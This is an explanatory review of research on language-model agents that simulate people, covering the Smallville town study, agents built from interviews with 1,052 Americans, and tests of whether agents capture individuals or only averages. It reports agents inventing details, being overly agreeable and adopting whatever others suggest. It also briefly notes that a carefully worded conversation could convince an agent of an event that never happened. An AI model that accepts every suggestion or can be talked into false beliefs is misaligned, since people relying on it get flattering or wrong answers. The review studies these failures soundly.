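To measure new relationships, the researchers asked each agent whether it knew of each other agent, once at the start and once at the end. They counted a pair as connected if both said yes, and again compared the answers with the memory streams. Of 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were false claims. The network's density is the number of connected pairs, $|E|$, divided by the number of possible pairs among the $|V|$ agents:

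$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Twenty-five agents form 300 possible pairs. The density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, so the number of connected pairs rose from about 50 to 222.

The agents made many new acquaintances in two days, but a single chat in the park could be enough for one agent to know of another. A better sign that the memory worked is that some agents used what they had learned about an acquaintance in later conversations. Sam met Latoya Williams on a walk, and she told him about a photography project. The next time they met, he asked how the project was going.

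Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party, including Maria and Klaus. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three said they had something else to do, among them Rajiv, who was busy preparing a show. The remaining four said they were interested in the party but hadn't planned to go that day.

The last group's absence from the party at Hobbs Cafe has at least two explanations. The agents may have behaved like people who are polite about an invitation and then stay home, or the program may have failed to retrieve the invitation when it wrote their plans for the day. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to look at what the program retrieved that morning. To know whether five out of twelve is a realistic turnout, the researcher would need figures from real parties.

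### Running the party again

Park and colleagues ran the town once for this evaluation. The model draws its words at random, so a second run could have gone differently. Larooij and Törnberg found that most of the 35 language-model simulations they reviewed relied on a single run, which they compare to drawing conclusions from a single case study.

*Infected Smallville* (2025) gives a partial answer here, because it reran the town to study how agents respond to the threat of disease. In three runs without the threat, news of the party reached 13, 12 and 13 agents, very close to the original result. Eight, six and eight agents attended, not counting Isabella, so the original turnout of five was a little low.

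The runs with a disease threat show why attendance counts need to be checked against what the agents did. Recorded attendance fell to one, two and one, but two of these runs had no party. Two of the agents counted as attending had come to the cafe for their own reasons, and Sam learned from Isabella when he arrived that she had postponed the party.

The party figures therefore seem fairly stable, but a much simpler model than a town of generative agents can reproduce them. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* reduces the episode to a word-of-mouth model. Its researchers asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to decide whether to pass on the invitation and whether to attend. They fitted two probability curves to these decisions, one for telling an acquaintance (which is more likely between close friends) and one for going to the party. They then simulated the news spreading through a network of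 25 people. When each person had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 people heard the news and 4.5 attended.

The match depends on the assumed network. When each agent had four acquaintances, the news reached about 7 of the 25 agents. It reached about 19 with ten acquaintances each, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. The researchers didn't have Smallville's actual network, so they chose six acquaintances as a plausible number, and they don't claim to have derived the 13.

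The published densities allow a rough check. A density of 0.167 among 25 agents means that each knew about four others on average at the start ($0.167 \times 24 \approx 4$), and 0.74 means that each knew about 18 at the end. On the starting network alone, the simple model would predict about 7 informed agents. The actual number was 13, presumably because the agents kept meeting new neighbours and telling them. The spread of the invitation therefore depends heavily on who meets whom, which the town's map and the agents' daily routines largely determine, so the figure of 13 is not evidence of humanlike memory or judgment.

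### How the agents went wrong

Park and colleagues openly report the agents' failures, some of which happened because the program didn't retrieve the right memory from the stream. In one odd case, Tom Moreno, who worked with John at the pharmacy, was asked about Isabella's party. He said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the election with her there. The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

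Agents rarely invented whole experiences, but they did add details to real ones. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the language model's training data about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

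Other mistakes concerned places. As the agents learned about more locations, some began having lunch at the bar, which the researchers had intended as an evening meeting place. Agents also walked into shops after closing time. The dormitory bathroom had room for only one person, but agents walked in on each other because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several. The researchers suggest describing it as a "one-person bathroom". This would probably work, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance, and one reason for using a language model was to avoid that work.

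The failures that matter most for simulating people are that the agents were too formal and too agreeable. Mei would greet her husband formally, ask politely about his day, and end the conversation by telling him it was good talking to him "as always". Isabella rarely said no when others suggested additions to her Valentine's party that didn't suit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Over time her own interests changed too, and when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

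Park and colleagues tentatively attribute both the formality and the agreeableness to instruction tuning, which trains a model to be helpful and polite to its user. This explanation is convincing for what the agents said, though the researchers didn't test it on a model without that training. Isabella's new love of literature probably has a second cause, which is that her summary was regularly rebuilt from her memories. An idea she politely accepts one day can become part of her description the next. Similarly, when Klaus was asked in his interview what inspired him, he mentioned medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, which sound more like his neighbours' interests than his own. The separate identity store that Platnick and colleagues later built addresses this second cause, but an agent with a fixed identity can still be too polite to refuse what others suggest.

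An agent that accepts every suggestion is a serious problem for a shop that wants simulated customers, because it will also accept a bad answer from the shop's assistant.

Raters who look at one answer at a time can easily miss inconsistencies between conversations. In one example from Park and colleagues, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore and finds him out of touch. In another, he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and will get a lot of support. In a third, John tells a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. The examples may come from different runs, and real people sometimes tell different neighbours different things. Still, although each line is believable, a pollster couldn't tell from these conversations how to record Tom's vote.

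### From a believable agent to a realistic town

Park told Stanford HAI in 2023 that believable individual agents should also behave like humans collectively, and compared the effect to dominoes. This is plausible, since a society consists of individuals and their interactions, but errors too small to notice in one agent can add up when all the agents share them. For example, if all 25 agents never say no, nobody in town resists invitations, rumours or bad ideas, even though any one of these agents would just seem nice.

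According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), researchers in the field commonly make the mistake of showing that their agents are believable and then treating the whole simulation as validated, even for situations that nobody has observed. To be valid for those situations, the simulation would have to produce its results for the same reasons that people do. Larooij and Törnberg found that 22 of the 35 simulations in their review relied on subjective judgments as their only main form of validation. They would instead ask whether a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use. The town did well as a demonstration for game designers, but Park and colleagues never tested it as a forecast of how news spreads among real neighbours.

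A short review posted on PREreview calls the evaluation "largely qualitative and subjective". It was subjective, since the raters gave their opinions of what was convincing, but calling it qualitative is a little unfair, because the experiment had 100 raters and a significance test.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that two days is a short time, that the human baseline was modest, and that they didn't vary the language model or the settings. They warn that agents may reproduce stereotypes and may be less believable as members of marginalised groups, because the training text contains less about them. They add that someone could use a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened. They advise that generative agents should never replace real human input in studies or design. They recommend using the agents to try out ideas early on, when participants are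 hard to find, and to test theories that would be risky to test on people.

Park later drew the distinction more sharply in slides for a 2024 Stanford course, where he described believable agents as offering an "illusion of life" and accurate simulations as predictions of the future. Testing a prediction requires ground truth, meaning a record of what real people did or said. Smallville had none because its inhabitants were all invented.

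## Agents built from interviews with 1,052 real people

To check agents against real people, Park and a larger team built agents of real Americans and asked the agents and the Americans the same questions. They released the results in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In its best-known finding, the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

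The team has since revised the paper twice, changing the title each time. The April 2026 version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, found that a long interview is hardly better than a set of survey answers. The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the tests with a 2026 model and reports less favourable results for the agents on several points.

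### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited the participants from an online panel that people join voluntarily. It set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party to make the group resemble the adult population. The match was fairly close for race but poor for education, with 2.3% of the participants not having finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. By the firm's count, 1,458 people completed the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them also completed the second. The agents therefore represent people willing to complete a two-hour interview and two long rounds of questions, for $60 and then $30.

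The interviewer was Isabella, a voice program that participants knew was an AI. Its script came from the American Voices Project, whose researchers interview a representative sample of Americans for about three hours each. Park and colleagues shortened this script instead of writing their own because they might have tailored their own questions to the later tests. The interview starts with the participant's life story, which is given a little over ten minutes, and goes on to family, work, health, money, politics, race, religion and encounters with the police.

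Each scripted question has a time limit, within which the program decides after every reply whether to ask a follow-up or move on. It transcribes the reply and gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the current question, the last 5,000 characters of the conversation and brief notes about the participant. The model judges whether the question has been answered and, if not, writes a follow-up. For example, someone who gives their profession as "I am a dentist" gets the next question, while someone who mentions enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails. The model condenses the interview into the notes, a simpler version of Smallville's reflections, so that the program doesn't have to resend the whole interview each time.

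On average, the AI interviewer asked 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in the script, and participants spoke about 6,500 words. The team had first tried the method in 35 pilot interviews, ten of them conducted by humans. Agents built from the AI interviewer's transcripts predicted survey answers as well as agents built from the human interviewers' transcripts, but with so few interviews, the pilot could only have detected a large difference.

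### From transcript to agent

Each agent's prompt contains the whole interview transcript, followed by a few questions with their answer options and an instruction to answer as this person would. These agents are much simpler than the ones in Smallville, since they don't plan their days and no program searches their memories.

With GPT-4o, the team had the model write "expert reflections", short notes on the participant from the viewpoint of several social sciences, which the program put in the prompt with the transcript. The model then reasoned through each answer option before choosing one. For the latest version, the team switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped both steps because they no longer affected accuracy. Reflection made the 2023 agents more convincing, but it seems unnecessary for a stronger model that has the full transcript.

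### Dividing by the person's own consistency

After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

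The repeat was necessary because people often change their answers for no obvious reason. In the first version of the study, participants gave the same GSS answer both times in 81.25% of cases. It would be unfair to expect an agent to predict someone's answers much better than that person can repeat them. Park and colleagues therefore divided the agent's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency and called the result normalised accuracy. Using the averages,

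$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{agent's accuracy}}{\text{person's consistency}} = \frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85$$

It is easy to misread this as 85% of answers correct. The agents got about 69% right and 31% wrong.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Ruth answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%, more or less at random. Her two answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. An agent that always answers "yes" for her is right with probability 0.80, so its normalised accuracy is $0.80 / 0.68 \approx 1.18$. The two-week repeat is a sensible benchmark, but because the best possible score can be above 1, an agent that scores 0.85 may be further from perfect than the number suggests.

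For comparison, the team built agents from much less information. One kind received only the participant's political ideology, party, race, gender and age, in the style of Argyle and colleagues' backstories, and scored 0.71. Another kind received a short paragraph that the participant had written to describe themselves to a stranger, and scored 0.70. The interviews clearly helped, as the researchers had predicted in a registration made before they collected the data.

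The weaker agents' scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. In the latest version of the paper, GPT-4o with demographic facts scores 56.2%, while choosing the sample's most common answer to every question scores 59.3% on the same questions. Later survey tests take this further by comparing agents with the average answer to each question.

Park and colleagues also tested more directly whether the agents simulate particular people. They had Claude Opus 5.5 answer the GSS with no information about anyone, which gives the model's default answers. Agents given demographic facts agreed with these defaults 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Agents given both the interview and the person's other survey answers agreed with the defaults 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the extra information moves the model away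 from its default answers and towards those of a particular person.

### Personality and money

The first version reported normalised scores of 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for the economic games. These scores are based on correlations and overstate how well the agents distinguish between people.

The personality questionnaire gives each person a score on five traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. For each participant, the team correlated the person's five scores with the agent's. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so an agent can do well on this measure just by giving typical answers. In the latest version, agents with only demographic facts reach 0.73 and interview agents reach 0.83. A harder test correlates each trait across people, to see whether more extraverted people have more extraverted agents, for example. This correlation averages 0.56 for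 the interview agents, compared with 0.86 between the participants' own scores the first and second time they took the questionnaire.

Dividing by consistency can also mislead here. In the latest version, agents built from both interviews and surveys get a normalised personality score of 1.00, although their raw correlation is 0.86 and the participants' is 0.95. This is probably because the team computes the ratio for each person and then averages the ratios, so a few very inconsistent people can raise the average a lot. The latest version gives the raw figures in its main text and moves the normalised ones to a supplement.

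The problem is clearer in the games. In one, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. Other games ask participants to split $5 with someone or to contribute to a common pot. A correlation across the five games mostly measures whether an agent can predict which games draw large amounts. Within a single game, the correlation between participants' choices and those of their interview agents averages only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' first choices and their choices when they repeated the game.

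In the first version, the agent types did not differ significantly in their average error on the games, and they still don't with Claude Opus 5.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the errors range from 0.27 to 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everyone gives 0.28. In the $3 game, people sent 68% of their money on average, while every type of agent sent between 51% and 59%. The model sends half when it has no information about the person, so the agents seem to stay close to its default.

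Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act when money is involved. When Claude Opus 5.5 searched 200 of the transcripts for information that would help predict a participant's play, it found some in only 5.5% of cases. Accepting store credit for a broken lamp is also a choice about money, so an agent that knows a customer's opinions may not be able to predict whether the customer will accept it.

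### The five experiments

Before a large project to rerun published studies had any results, the team chose its experiments from that project. In each experiment, participants in two conditions read or recall different things, and the researcher compares their responses. For example, participants imagine being a typist who either badly needs clients or doesn't, then decide whether to offer a new client a free sample.

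The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between effect sizes in agents and in people. This is weak evidence because there were only five experiments, and one was an outlier. The first version put the human effect in an experiment about a nursing-home employee at 9.45 standard deviations, but the latest version puts it at 0.41. The other four human effects in the latest version are all below 1, so a value of 9.45 would have largely determined the correlation. The latest correlation for interview agents is 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.99.

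A high correlation also doesn't show that the effects are the right size. In the first version, the agents' effects were about 1.3 to 9 times as large as the human ones. In the typist experiment, the effect was 2.97 for agents and 0.33 for people. Using a newer model has not fixed this. The table gives the latest effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| What the experiment varied | People | Interview agents | Demographic agents |
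|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a nursing-home employee did harm on purpose | 0.41 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| Whether a coin flip or a person denied someone a bonus | 0.37 | 2.84 | 5.61 |
| Whether the participant recalled stepping into friends' conflict or staying out | 0.90 | 4.70 | 7.38 |
| Whether a potential victim had a name and a personality | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| How much a typist depended on clients | 0.33 | 1.73 | 32.37 |

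The last effect size for the demographic agents is absurdly large because the calculation divides by the spread of answers, and there was almost none. All 513 agents in one condition made the same choice, and 538 of 539 in the other made the opposite one. The interview agents have a milder form of the same problem. Park and colleagues attribute about 36% of the interview agents' exaggeration to answers that vary too little within each condition, and the rest to differences between the conditions that are too large.

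This would ruin the planning of a real experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Because $d$ is squared, an effect that looks five times too large leads to a sample about 25 times too small. For the typist experiment, the human effect calls for 145 people per group, but the interview agents' effect suggests that 7 would be enough.

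The interview agents' best result was reproducing a null result. The original paper, published in 2017, found that people were more willing to harm a stranger for money when the stranger was described in dehumanising terms. The 1,052 participants showed no significant effect, and neither did their interview agents. The agents with demographic facts did show the effect, as a model would if it were repeating what it had read about the original paper. This suggests that interviews can correct a model's tendency to repeat published findings, although it is only one case. The separate replication project did find the effect in its own participants, so its absence here may be peculiar to this sample.

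### Why interviews lost their lead over surveys

In the first version of the paper, agents given survey answers instead of the interview transcript scored 0.76 on a random subset of 100 participants, well below the interview agents' 0.85. In April 2026, Park and colleagues reported 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for the two combined and 74% for demographic facts.

Part of the interviews' advantage came from questions that appeared in both the interview and the GSS, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. The team used GPT-4.1 to compare all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, checked the results by hand and removed 27 GSS questions from the scoring. One of them was the participant's star sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth given in the interview. For the interview agents with GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 68.85%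 to 65.6%. The participants' own consistency also fell, from 81.25% to 79.5%, because the removed questions covered facts that people rarely forget. The ratio of accuracy to consistency dropped only from 0.85 to 0.83.

The survey agents' score rose more, from 0.76 to 0.82. In the first version, an agent predicting one GSS answer could not see any other answer from the same section of the survey. Now the team withholds only the answer to the question itself. This makes the task easier, because the agent can see answers to closely related questions, such as those about how someone voted in 2016. Neither rule is quite fair, since the old one left the survey agents with little on the topic while the interview agents still had whatever the participant said about it, and the new one lets the survey agents rely on answers unusually close to the one they are predicting. The sample also grew from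 100 people to all 1,052, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise comes from the new rule.

The latest version compares both models on the remaining 150 questions, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Written self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
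| Other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The newer model scored roughly four points higher than the older one with every type of input, and adding an interview to the demographic facts raised scores by about nine points. The table's 0.71 for GPT-4o with demographic facts is lower than the 74% in the April abstract.

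Interview agents do better on facts about a person's life and on self-descriptions, and survey agents do better on most attitudes. This makes sense given what people talk about in interviews. On average, a transcript contains the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to another three. For example, someone who has been on disability for 17 years probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For questions about political attitudes, the transcript contains the answer only 2% of the time.

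The agents may not need the full two-hour interview. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removes the participant's way of speaking, gave 68.7%. Survey predictions evidently depend on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it. A user simulator also has to reproduce how people speak, since real customers can be as terse as Ruth. The team tested the agents on closed questions, games and experiments, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether an agent can write a message as the person it simulates would.

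For comparison, the team trained a standard statistical method, gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict each GSS answer from a person's other survey answers and demographic facts. When it could learn from 200 other participants' answers to the question, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview agents. A researcher who can ask the question of a few hundred people who have already filled in a survey may not need a language model. The agents are more useful for a question that nobody has answered yet.

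The team got a better result still by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable model, on other participants' interviews and answers. It reached 75.2%, compared with 62.2% after the same training with only demographic facts, so most of the gain depended on knowing a lot about each person.

### Who the agents predict badly

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Park and colleagues measure these differences as the best-predicted group's accuracy minus the worst-predicted group's. According to the April 2026 abstract, interviews and surveys reduced these gaps across racial and ideological groups. The latest results support this for ideology but not for race.

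The gap between ideological groups on the GSS is 7.9 points when agents are given demographic facts and 5.2 when they are given interviews and surveys combined. With interviews alone, it is 6.9, which is not a statistically reliable improvement over demographic facts. The gap between racial groups is 1.8 points with demographic facts and 3.6 with interviews.

A gap in accuracy between groups may not come from the model, because some groups also repeat their own answers less reliably. The participants' consistency differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups and by 3.7 between racial groups, close to the gaps for the better-informed agents. The agents were least accurate for people without a high-school diploma and people with household incomes under $10,000, who also changed their answers the most. But only about 24 participants had no diploma, so the study provides little evidence about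 them.

The agents also don't reliably predict which groups an experiment affects more. Across the five experiments and six ways of dividing the participants, interview agents showed ten significant differences between subgroups, eight of which did not appear in the human data. The human samples may have been too small to reveal some real differences, but a researcher who relied on the agents would probably report several false ones.

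### Consent and access

The interviews cover arrests, illnesses, debts and drug use. A friend could recognise a speaker from the life story even if the transcript used pseudonyms. The team spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. Participants learned that the researchers would build models to simulate how they might behave, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from their words than was possible at the time.

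Participants can withdraw at any point, and the researchers have promised to honour deletion requests, as best they can, for 25 years after the study. If an agent consists of a transcript in a prompt, deleting the transcript deletes the agent. Withdrawal is harder if a model has been fine-tuned on the transcript, because deleting the transcript doesn't remove its influence from the model. The team would have to delete or retrain the model.

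Park told Stanford HAI in 2025 that an agent is like genomic data and should belong to the person it represents. Researchers had to apply to use the agents, and participants could see in a log what their own agents were used for. According to the latest version of the paper, the team has not publicly released the interviews or the agents. Academic researchers can apply for the participants' de-identified survey answers and the agents' answers to the same questions, and the code is public.

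The consent terms rule out commercial use, which matters because three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding Simile and revised the paper afterwards. The founders would benefit from impressive results, but the revised paper no longer shows an advantage for interviews and describes more of the agents' faults.

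A company that wants agents of its own customers would therefore have to interview them and get their consent, which the shop skipped when it built a simulated Ruth from her old messages. The agents would save money only if the company had many questions to ask. In this study, an answer cost about $0.003 from an interview agent, at list prices, and about $0.12 from a participant in the second round. If the $60 payment for the first round counts as the price of building an agent, the agent becomes cheaper than asking the person after about 530 answers.

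## Surveys that test whether agents capture individuals or averages

Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a survey question, and people repeat their answers 85% of the time when someone asks them again. An agent that always says yes is right about 80% of people, so its normalised accuracy is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 0.94$$

That is higher than the 0.85 that made the agents of 1,052 Americans well known, even though this agent contains no information about any individual. It scores well because most people give the same answers.

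Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found a real case very close to this one in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They rescored agents simulating 2,058 people, each prompted with a long record of that person's survey answers. The agents were 89.0% as accurate as the people's own repeated answers. They then predicted the item mean, the average answer to each question, for everybody without using the agents. This was 92.6% as accurate on the same measure.

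Few researchers had checked whether agents capture individuals or only averages. Of 52 studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared simulated answers with those of the same individuals across several questions, and none of the six gave the item mean as a baseline. The latest version of the 1,052-person study does report a similar baseline, the most common answer to each question, and its interview agents beat it by about ten percentage points. So the objection applies less to some agents than to others, but readers can't tell how much it applies to a study's agents if the study leaves out the baseline.

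### Subtracting the average answer

To remove the credit that an agent gets for knowing what people in general think, Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the item mean. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ is the agent's prediction and $\bar z_i$ is the item mean, the two deviations are

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar z_i \qquad\qquad \hat d_{pi} = \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i$$

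Suppose customers rate store credit at 60 on average and Ruth rates it at 90, a deviation from the average of 30. An agent that predicts 62 for her has a deviation of 2, so it has captured very little of what is unusual about Ruth. The researchers correlate the agents' deviations with people's own over all people and questions, and square the result. This "de-meaned $R^2$" is 100% if the agents' deviations rise and fall in exact proportion to people's own, and near zero if the two are unrelated.

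They applied this to predictions other teams' models had made for four datasets. The Megastudy consists of 18 later studies with people from the same pool as the 2,058. For the election survey, they used the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues released. The accuracy measures differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned $R^2$ |
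|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the 2,058 people | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Megastudy | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| 40 experiments the model was not trained on | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |
| 2016 election survey, four questions | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |

The item mean outperforms the models every time, but the models' small successes with individuals are not due to chance. When the researchers randomly swapped the Megastudy predictions between participants 10,000 times, the figure that had been 4.44% never exceeded 0.036%.

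People's inconsistency does not fully explain why the agents predicted their deviations so poorly. Ahn and colleagues tested this using 49 of the questions, which the 2,058 people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. The stable share is the most that any predictor could explain, and the agents explained 5.28% of the variation, only about 9% of that maximum.

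Most of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, comes from people's reactions to specific questions. Ruth, for example, may be unusually fond of store credit and unusually annoyed by chatbots. The other 6.4 points come from a general tendency, with some people giving higher ratings than others to nearly everything. The agents recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

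Richer descriptions of people improve the predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, de-meaned $R^2$ was 0.10% with no description, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Nobody has run this test on the strongest models of late 2026, but switching models would have to help far more than it has so far for agents to capture individuals well.

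It is hard to say whether the descriptions lack the necessary information or the model fails to use it. The agents recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten policy questions, but only 0.4 on 29 questions on other topics. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, recovered 15.35% from the same records, about three times as much as the agents. But it was also trained on other participants' answers to each question, which the agents were not given.

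After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's answers in the Megastudy varied 93% as much as people's, up from 63%, but its recovery of the question-specific part fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The added variation therefore mostly failed to match the actual differences between individuals. This may explain why fine-tuning looks more useful in Kolluri, Wu and colleagues' *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, which reports a 36% improvement in matching the distribution of answers in unseen studies. When Ahn and colleagues scored a model from that project on individuals in unseen studies, it got 1.83%, compared with 1.77% for an ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

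A big practical weakness of using the item mean instead of agents is that someone has to survey people to find it. Before a survey, agents may provide the best available estimate of the average. In the Megastudy, the model's average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's averages and differed from them by an average of 8.6 points out of 100. That might be accurate enough for deciding which questions to ask, but it is too inaccurate for estimating a close vote.

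### Which answers agents predict well

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, examined where agents succeed, using data from the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. For each of two tasks, they built agents from what 500 people had told the panel before 2023, then had the agents predict those people's later answers to multiple-choice questions.

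On the panel's recurring topics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers when it had no information about that person. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 50.7%, and adding a profile and the most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. The same additions improved the simulation of the population as a whole much more. The distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.31.

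The agents came closest to the real distributions on family, politics, values and religion. They were worse on leisure, personality and social life, which depend more on experiences that the earlier answers might not mention. They also predicted individuals better when a question had few answer options, when most people gave the same answer, and when the respondent was fairly typical.

These results are useful for planning a survey, but they partly reflect the item-mean problem again. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, an agent that always gives that answer will do well. Jia and colleagues compared their agents with a model that had no personal information rather than with the most common human answer. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* that a description of the person should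 matter most when people disagree, because a model's default answer already tends towards the majority view. An agent can therefore do well on a question even if its information about the person contributes nothing.

Jia and colleagues also clustered real people by the similarity of their answers and did the same with their agents. On the recurring topics, the two sets of clusters agreed about as much as they would by chance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and only slightly more in the other. A shop that used such agents to divide its customers into types would probably get the types wrong, even if its estimate of the share who accept store credit was about right.

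### Why an average can be right when individuals are wrong

Errors about individuals can cancel. If an agent rates Ruth's willingness to take store credit 20 points too high and her neighbour's 20 points too low, their average is correct. With $N$ people and independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, the error in the average is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

so errors of 20 points shrink to about 1 point over 400 people. Errors that the agents share don't shrink at all.

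Agents' errors matter even less in experiments, because the main result is a difference between two averages. Suppose one group of customers reads an apology before the offer of store credit and another reads only the offer. If the agents are 15 points too agreeable in both groups, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, so the model only has to get the effect of the apology right.

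This helps explain the best evidence in favour of simulated people. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate people's responses in each condition. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating published results.

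GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study's later publication in *Nature*, notes that the model predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that averaging its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. A researcher choosing between ten versions of a vaccination message could reasonably use GPT-4 to pick three to test, but couldn't rely on its predictions to decide whether the winning message is worth paying for.

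Predictions also get worse for interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor, such as when an apology helps only with angry customers. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulation is already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They also argue that researchers have tried only a few of the available ways to improve it. They suggest, for example, having the model predict as an expert what a person would say, instead of playing the person, which might reduce the influence of its training to please users.

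Anthis and colleagues acknowledge obstacles to simulating people with language models, such as a lack of diversity in the models' responses. In one game they describe, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always pick 19 or 20, while people's choices vary much more, with a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues consider such problems tractable. The results so far give that view some support for simulating averages, but Ahn and colleagues' results with richer prompts and fine-tuning are discouraging for simulating individuals.

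### Opinions that fit together too well

Researchers often want to know which opinions go together, and they can't learn this from averages, even correct ones. If half of the public wants more spending on veterans and half wants stricter climate policy, these could be the same people or different people, and the averages would be the same.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used three models to simulate respondents to three American surveys, giving each simulated respondent a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among the simulated respondents as among the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The most recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on every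 measure.

Everyone in the simulation holds consistent opinions across political issues, but real people are less consistent. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistent sets of opinions.

The usual remedies are to make the model's choice of words more random, tell it to avoid stereotypes, or give each simulated person a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these lower the correlations largely by making each person's answers more random. In one survey, real respondents changed sides on 8.1% of questions over ten days. With these remedies, people simulated by the Qwen model changed sides on 14.9% to 18.1%, so a researcher would see extra shifts in opinion that nothing had caused.

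Their own method randomly assigns each simulated person lasting traits: a level of political engagement, the importance of six broad values, and some views that depart from the party line, such as being more conservative on taxes than most fellow Democrats. People with low engagement get the most of these departures, and highly engaged people get none.

The program then makes each person's answers more consistent by raising the model's probabilities to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1:

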